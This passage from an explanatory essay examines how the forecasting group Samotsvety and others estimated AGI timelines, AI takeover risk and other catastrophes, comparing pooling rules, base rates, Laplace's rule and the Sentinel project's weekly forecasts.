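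The group called its September figures "a bit lower" than the new ones. In September it had given AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, and now six of the eight forecasters thought it at least 50% likely by 2039. The members had spent time with new AI systems and watched other people build on them. They had also moved from very general methods, such as treating each past year without AGI as a failed attempt, towards thinking through AI progress year by year. They estimated that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a conflict over Taiwan.

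But the definition of AGI had also changed, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from forecasters changing their minds. AGI now meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the AI from a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, at least half of the judges must find the AI more human than at least a third of the human participants.

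Samotsvety told its forecasters to read this definition "in spirit", because judges might still identify an AI by some quirk long after it became enormously capable. This instruction is sensible, but it makes the forecast harder to score, and some of the disagreement may come from different interpretations of the question. The group also warned that members interested in AI may have been more likely to take part, and that its track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within 12 months.

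### Sempere's doubts about forecasting AI

Later in 2023 Sempere set out more general problems in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, with early input from Yagudin. One is that habits that work over a year may fail over decades. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for most short questions. But if, for example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who says 2% until it happens, which takes 50 years on average.

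Even the catastrophe does little to correct the ranking. Over 49 quiet years and one disaster, the forecaster who was right gets a total Brier penalty of 0.98, against 1.00 for the one who said a disaster was impossible.

Evidence on long-range forecasts is thin. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified Superforecasters, who wrote in 2015 that no evidence showed anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. In a later study, experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Sempere thought this "isn't terrible", but predicting little change works best for slow-moving variables.

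Another problem is that questions about takeover or extinction resolve only when it is too late to use the answer. This also distorts forecasters' incentives. Sempere's example is a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. A forecaster who earns money for accuracy should lean towards "no", because the money would hardly matter if the answer were "yes".

With a Brier score one can work out how far to lean. If a reward is worth w times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, the forecaster does best by reporting

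w × o,

where o is the odds he actually believes. Someone who thinks a takeover is 25% likely, and that money would be worth a tenth as much afterwards, should report 3.2%. If nobody would be left to collect the reward, he should report 0%.

Publishing a forecast can also change the risk it estimates. Suppose a published forecast of 25% would alarm governments into cutting the risk to 5%, while a forecast of 5% would alarm nobody and leave the risk at 25%. Neither forecast would be right once published. Forecasters could instead estimate the risk if nobody acts to reduce it, but that question can't be resolved once somebody does.

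The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to test AI forecasters on hypothetical questions of this kind. The institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which one can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This could show whether a forecaster understands such questions, but answers about the real world cannot be checked in the same way.

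Vague concepts make forecasting harder even when the events are close. Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI, and "existential risk" can mean extinction or the loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Even computing power per dollar is hard to measure when a company raises a billion dollars from its suppliers and pays it back to them for chips and a data centre. Forecasters can leave the definition loose and answer slightly different questions, as Samotsvety did with AGI, or put a great deal of effort into making it precise.

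Sempere's deepest doubt is about Bayesian reasoning itself, in which new evidence can only shift belief among hypotheses someone has already thought of. He suspected that AI forecasters are likely to be missing the true hypothesis, and pointed out that observers had largely failed to predict the rise of large language models. If no member of a group has thought of the true hypothesis, the group cannot find it by pooling forecasts, whatever rule it uses.

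### The workarounds and what they cost

One response is to ask about short-term proxies, such as scores on AI tests, but these may have little to do with the outcome that matters. Another is to ask several overlapping questions, for example using different definitions of AGI, and combine the answers into an index. This captures a vague idea better than any single question. But it takes more resources, forecasters find near-identical questions dull, and some ideas, such as "disempowering humanity", remain vague.

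One can also ask forecasters to predict what another group will say in a year about the long-term risk. Their answers can be scored on time, but this method rewards them for predicting opinions and takes more work to run.

A fourth option is to ask both short-term and long-term questions, wait for the short-term ones to resolve, and give more weight to the long-term forecasts of whoever did best. Sempere called this a "Faustian bargain". Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term forecasting, but he thought someone who considered the alternatives bad enough might accept the bargain anyway.

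That comparison with the alternatives is also why he forecasts. People trying to understand AI's dangers have relied on books about abstract superintelligence, think-tank reports, online arguments and the opinions of prominent intellectuals, and he thought none of these worked well. Replacing forecasts with written scenarios might be worse, since scenario writers can assume even more about how events will unfold and need not include any way of noticing that they are wrong. People who write down probabilities can at least discover earlier that one of their ideas is failing. But he thought forecasts would be more useful if they came with a detailed report and were meant to inform a particular decision, which is rare for AI forecasts.

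### A tournament with much lower numbers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 Superforecasters and 89 experts. The Superforecasters put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. The Superforecasters put the risk of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2.13%. Samotsvety's 25% is for an AI takeover, which need not kill anyone, and it assumes that no other catastrophe comes first. The figures are therefore not directly comparable, though the gap is still very large.

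Part of the gap comes from different views about when AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI almost as the FTX Foundation had, the Superforecasters gave it a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Samotsvety had given it a 32% chance within 20 years. But timing can't explain most of the gap. When the Superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their extinction forecast rose more than fourfold, which suggests about 1% or 2%. Samotsvety's forecast of an existential catastrophe on the same assumption was 38%.

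Pooling the two groups' forecasts would not settle the disagreement over how much weight each group's judgement deserves, because the result depends on those weights. If we treat 25% and 2.13% as answers to the same question, the geometric mean of odds is 7.8% when each group counts once, but 2.9% when each of the 11 members and 80 Superforecasters counts once. The arithmetic means are 13.6% and 4.9%, respectively.

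*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the Superforecasters lacked expertise in AI, while Samotsvety's members knew more about it but were also selected for their interest in it. The tournament had many more people than Samotsvety, and it rewarded them for predicting other forecasters' answers. Those who predicted these answers best gave the lowest estimates of AI risk, though being good at predicting opinions is not the same as being right about AI. Lifland trusted Samotsvety's aggregate more than one from Superforecasters, but admitted that he was biased.

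Sempere's Faustian bargain has since had a partial test. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's 38 resolved questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* People's accuracy on these questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risk, so weighting by short-term accuracy would not have clearly favoured either the worried or the unworried. Pooling did help on these questions, as the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's.

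### What has happened since

The low forecasts of AI progress have done badly. On four AI benchmarks in the tournament, the Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the Superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the next 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts less so, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. According to Alexander, top forecasters that summer gave AI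 only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September.

Superforecasters have since moved much closer to Samotsvety on timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 panel survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median Superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected this by 2047. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047, though the definition differs from the one in the 2022 survey. These results make Samotsvety's early dates for AGI look more reasonable than the tournament's later ones. They are much weaker evidence for Samotsvety's 25% chance of takeover, since we can't infer from rapid progress whether people will keep control of the resulting systems.

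Lifland's own forecasts have also moved a long way. In July 2022 he thought AGI was 50% likely by about 2050. By April 2025 that year had become 2031, and by January 2026 it was 2035. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was new evidence that AI was already making AI research progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

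## The catastrophe forecasts of 2024: base rates, models and untrimmed averages

In October 2024 seven members of Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of 16 possible catastrophes, including AI, pandemics and an alien invasion, would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. These forecasts will resolve sooner than most of the group's earlier ones about AI, and some of the catastrophes have happened often enough for the members to start from a base rate.

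One event can count under several headings. If an army used an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war, it would count under AI, biological weapons, war and world war. The published probabilities add up to about 98%, which means that the expected number of headings that will apply is about 0.98. Because one event can count more than once, the chance of at least one catastrophe must be lower than 98%.

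### A model or a pooled forecast

Sempere, who wrote up the results, used the best available models for volcanoes, asteroids, solar storms and exotic physics, and pooled the members' forecasts for the catastrophes the group had no model for.

The asteroid model is the simplest. An asteroid like the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 arrives about every 300 years, and Sempere gave it, generously, a 0.3% chance of hitting a dense urban area. This gives a 0.01% chance of such a hit per decade. A 100-metre asteroid arrives about every 1,000 years and has a 3% chance of hitting such an area, but also a 66% chance of being deflected first, so it adds another 0.01% per decade.

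Volcanoes were harder to forecast, and Sempere tried two methods. He first guessed that between three and ten eruptions in the past 2,000 years would each kill a million people if they happened today, which implies a 1.5–5% chance per decade. He then estimated the risk from eruptions of different sizes. Those one step below the largest historical ones happen every 50 to 100 years, but rarely near a big city that has had no time to evacuate. The largest happen every 500 to 1,000 years and can cause famine and disorder far away. Together, these gave a chance of only 0.094–0.48% per decade. He found the second method better grounded but raised the final range to 0.2–2% as a judgement call, and the summary table gives 1%.

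The models also involve a good deal of judgement, but a reader who disagrees with the volcano estimate can change one of its inputs, which is impossible with a bare forecast of 10%. However, the model estimates don't show how much the seven members disagreed.

### No trimming this time

For the other catastrophes, Samotsvety published the individual forecasts. The last two columns below apply other pooling rules to the same answers.

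| | Forecasts | Published aggregate | Trimmed | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 20%, 20%, 40%, 25%, 21.5% | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| Natural pandemic | 30%, 25%, 24%, 28%, 10%, 21.6% | 22% | 25% | 23% |
| AI | 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2%, 35% | 9.7% | 11% | 17% |
| US civil war | 2%, 0.5%, 3%, 2%, 0.05%, 2% | 0.92% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Alien invasion | 0.1%, 0.00000025%, 0.0001% | 0.00014% | 0.0001% | 0.033% |

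The published aggregates match the geometric mean of odds with no forecasts trimmed. Samotsvety had trimmed its nuclear forecasts two years earlier, and the post doesn't explain the change. It labels each aggregate a "geometric mean of forecaster probabilities", but for AI the geometric mean of the raw probabilities is 8.7%.

Without trimming, one very low forecast can again pull down the aggregate. A single forecast of 0.05% for a US civil war makes that aggregate about a third lower than it would be with trimming. For an alien invasion, the arithmetic mean is almost 250 times the published figure, because one of only three forecasters put the odds at about one in 400 million.

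The rule matters most for AI, because 10% and 17% could lead to different decisions. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

This calculation counts wars fought with AI, but in another comment, a forecaster doubted that such wars belonged under AI, so some of the disagreement may be about how to interpret the question. Another forecaster wavered between 0.2% and 20% and joked about polling himself and taking the geometric mean. That would give about 2%, and the arithmetic mean about 10%. Both numbers appear among the six forecasts.

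The summary table also differs from the detailed sections in a few places. It gives 23% for war and 12% for world war, while the detailed sections give 25% and 15%. Adding one forecast of 18% for war and one of 5% for world war to those in the detailed sections reproduces the table's figures, and 18% and 5% are also the lowest values in the table's ranges. For accidental chemical or biological disasters, adding a forecast of 2% changes the detailed section's 2.6% to the table's 2.4%. The arithmetic suggests that the table probably includes a late set of answers that the rest of the post omits.

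### Starting from past pandemics

For natural pandemics the members could count cases. Samotsvety listed four in the previous 100 years: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the flu of 1957–58. If each year has a 4% chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − (1 − 4/100)¹⁰ = 33.5%.

The 1918 flu falls just outside this period. Starting the count in 1918 adds a fifth pandemic and raises the result to about 38%.

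The base rate also depends on what one counts as an event. Pandemics killed more than a million people, adjusted for population growth, in 12 of the past 100 years. Treating each of those years as a separate event would give a 72% chance per decade, but the years cluster because HIV/AIDS and COVID-19 each killed people for years. Annual pandemic deaths rose from below the threshold to above it only four times, so Samotsvety counted four events.

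All six forecasters then went below the base rate of 33.5%, and their aggregate was 22%. The post gives improvements in medicine and what governments learned from COVID-19 as reasons to go lower. It also lists reasons to go higher, including bird flu, antibiotic resistance and the likelihood that fewer people would accept restrictions again. It doesn't give a weight for each reason, so the drop to 22% is a matter of judgement.

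### Laplace's rule and the solar storm

Counting works less well for an event that has happened once or never. If an event has never happened in 50 years, its past frequency is zero, but few people would call it impossible. Laplace's rule of succession deals with this by giving the next trial a probability of

(s + 1)/(n + 2),

where s is the number of times the event has happened in n trials. Fifty years without the event give 1/52, or 1.9%, for the next year. The rule assumes that, before seeing any evidence, one considers every possible frequency equally likely. As Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, this is often false: Laplace used the rule to estimate whether the sun would rise tomorrow, but we now know far more about the sun than a count of past sunrises.

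Samotsvety used the rule to estimate the chance of a solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859. Such a storm might bring down electrical grids. There had been one in 165 years, so the rule gives a chance of 2/167, or 1.2%, a year. The post also covers several other methods.

| Method | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Fit a curve to recent storms and extrapolate to larger ones | 0.7% |
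| Assume a 50% chance of another within 165 years, the time since 1859 | 4.1% |
| Use reconstructions of storms from further back | 6.4% |
| Assume a 50% chance within 103 years, counting from a storm in 1921 | 6.5% |
| Laplace's rule, from 1859 | 11.3% |
| Laplace's rule, from 1921 | about 17% |

The highest estimate is almost 25 times the lowest, which comes from David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He assumed that ordinary storms provide a lot of information about extreme ones. If he is right, there was only an 11% chance of a Carrington-sized storm, like the one in 1859, in the past 165 years. He could be right, but the members preferred the other approaches.

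Laplace's rule has the opposite problem here, because a record that starts in 1859 because of that year's storm is guaranteed to contain one. Leaving that storm out of the count gives 1/167 a year, or about 5.8% per decade, which is close to the estimate from the longer record. Sempere left out the opening event when he applied the rule to volcanoes, starting with the eruption of Tambora in 1815 and using 1/209 a year. The same post therefore applies the rule in two ways that differ by about a factor of two.

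Sempere's appendix mentions a smaller flaw. He used the same yearly chance for all ten years, but each year without the event is evidence that it is rare and should lower the chance for the next. Updating the chance each year gives 11.1% instead of 11.3%, so the shortcut changes the result little when the record is much longer than the forecast period.

### From a storm to a million deaths

Because even a Carrington-sized storm might kill few people, Samotsvety multiplied the chance of the storm, 4.1–11.3%, by the chance that it would kill a million people, 0.01–10%. The published range is 0.00066–0.71%, which is narrower than the 0.00041–1.13% produced by multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together.

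The published range follows if both inputs are 90% intervals of lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. The first interval extends from its middle by a factor of 1.66 each way, and the second by a factor of 31.6. The product then extends by a factor of

exp(√((ln 1.66)² + (ln 31.6)²)) ≈ 33

from its middle of 0.022%, since both inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once.

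Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the chance of mass death, for which the post gives little evidence. The members had several methods and 165 years of history to estimate the chance of the storm itself, but their final estimate depends much more on their guess about mass death, which spans a factor of 1,000.

The summary table gives 0.2% for solar storms, which matches the mean of this distribution and is more than nine times its median. So the group seems to have averaged arithmetically over the uncertainty in its model, and geometrically over the disagreement between its members. This fits Sevilla's advice to use the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. But this approach makes the rows harder to compare, because the table makes solar storms look ten times as dangerous as asteroids even though the solar storm median is about the same as the 0.02% for asteroids.

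### Sempere's nuclear model

In March 2022 Sempere applied Laplace's rule to an event that had never happened, a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. His model, which Samotsvety published with its London forecast, counted from 1953 and gave a probability of 1/71 a year, or 0.12% a month. He halved the monthly figure to 0.06%, commenting that "Laplace tends to overestimate stuff". The halving brought his estimate close to the group's aggregate of 0.067%.

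Starting the record in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon, makes little difference, giving 0.056% after halving. Using only the most relevant years causes a larger problem, because the rule cannot account for why those years were chosen. Samotsvety thought the risk had fallen since the Cold War because governments had learned from close calls and found better ways to de-escalate. But starting in 1991 raises the estimate from 1.4% to 3% a year before halving, since the record of peace is shorter.

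Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does particularly badly when the record is short and there is already reason to think the event is rare. With a short record, the answer also depends on how one divides time into trials. After one year without an event, the rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next year if each year is a trial, but 48% if each month is. More careful methods start from what one knows about the event, instead of treating all frequencies as equally likely. Sempere's halving was a rough way to do this.

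### When past cases mislead

By October 2022 some members doubted that base rates helped much in forecasting the war in Ukraine. One forecaster in Samotsvety's update wrote that the usual technique of carefully building base rates was "less applicable". Another recalled that Superforecasters had relied too much on certain base rates before the invasion and had underestimated Putin's willingness to take risks.

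The first of these forecasters cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasts shouldn't go below 5% if a decision depends on one person. Outsiders can't see most of that person's incentives and constraints, and the person may be badly misinformed. Three of the seven forecasters still put the probability of Russia using a nuclear weapon within a month below 5%.

The rule is a useful warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't specify a time period. Applying it afresh every month would imply a 46% chance of nuclear use within a year, while the group's forecast was 16%. If a leader could make a decision on any day but keeps not making it, forecasters eventually have to lower their estimate below any fixed minimum.

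Samotsvety's most detailed account of a misleading base rate concerns *Moore v. Harper*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide how far state courts can overrule state legislatures on the rules for federal elections. North Carolina's highest court had thrown out a map of voting districts that heavily favoured Republicans. In February 2023 Greg Justice forecast an 81% chance that the Supreme Court, if it ruled at all, would find that the state courts had been wrong.

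He started from the rate at which the Supreme Court overturns the state-court decisions it reviews, which is 76%, partly because the justices tend to choose decisions they want to correct. He then studied the justices' earlier opinions and their questions at the hearing, and put the chance of a vote against the state court at 85% for Brett Kavanaugh and 70% for John Roberts. The Supreme Court instead upheld the decision. *Moore v. Harper* (2023) in the *Harvard Law Review* reports that the Court held that state courts may exercise "ordinary judicial review" in such cases.

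In Samotsvety's *1-Year Post-mortem Analysis* (2023), Justice refused to attribute this to bad luck, since a forecaster could excuse any mistake that way. He tried four other reference classes, none of which would have led him to expect the actual result. The Supreme Court upheld 25% of lower-court judgments in closely divided cases, 22% in civil rights cases and 17% where the lower court's decision had been liberal. Of the Court's own rulings, 41% leaned liberal.

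He concluded that a base rate can fail when a case has features that are rare in the reference class and strongly affect the outcome. Overturning the decision would have been unusually disruptive, and the justices had trouble defining a rule for when a state court goes too far. Justice had concentrated on the justices' ideology and assumed they would find wording for whatever ruling they wanted. He also thought that so much research had made him too confident, although little of it helped him predict the ruling.

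His adjustment made the forecast worse. The base rate alone would have had a Brier score of 0.58, and his 81% scored 0.66. Still, an event with a 19% chance happens about one time in five, and he knew the result when he identified the features that mattered. Testing his explanation would require checking whether the Supreme Court upholds other decisions that would be disruptive to overturn. He would have liked a base rate for such cases but found disruption hard to measure.

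### Sentinel

As of February 2026, the October 2024 forecasts were the newest post on Samotsvety's blog. By then, some members had begun forecasting weekly for Sentinel, a group that Sempere founded with the software engineer Rai Sur to spot and respond to emerging catastrophes. Sempere and Sur's *Sentinel Funding Memo* (2024) lists four forecasters as of August 2024, all members of Samotsvety.

Sentinel collects millions of news items a week and uses language models to pick out the most important. Its forecasters discuss these and estimate probabilities. The weekly briefs usually give an aggregate and a range, and sometimes the previous figure. In a 2025 brief, for example, Sentinel put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December at 52%, with a range of 36–65%, down from 61% a week earlier.

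When a reader asked in March 2026 what these numbers meant, Sentinel replied that the aggregate is the geometric mean of its own forecasters' estimates and that the range runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. Sentinel didn't mention trimming or specify whether it averages odds or probabilities. The choice would seldom matter much: for forecasts of 36% and 65%, the geometric mean of odds gives 51% and that of probabilities gives 48%. The briefs also don't explain whether forecasters answer before or after seeing one another's numbers.

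The forecasters don't always follow the 5% rule of thumb. In November 2024 Sentinel (2024) gave a 0.46% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon on Ukrainian soil by the end of 2025, and the highest individual forecast was 0.8%.

Sentinel publishes the range of estimates and sometimes explains outliers, which trimming would hide from readers. In an April 2026 brief, Sempere (2026) reported a 1.6% chance of a US civil war by 2030, rising to 2% if enough states agreed to award the presidency to the winner of the national popular vote and the agreement survived. He added that one forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7% under that condition.

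Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026) reported a larger outlier without explaining it. In June, Sentinel's forecasters put the chance of Ukraine controlling all of Crimea by the end of the year at 14%, with a range of 3–75%. A reader called the range "utterly insane", arguing that Ukraine's depleted army could not easily retake Crimea even after cutting off its supplies. If five people gave forecasts, leaving out the 75% would have cut the aggregate to about 7%.
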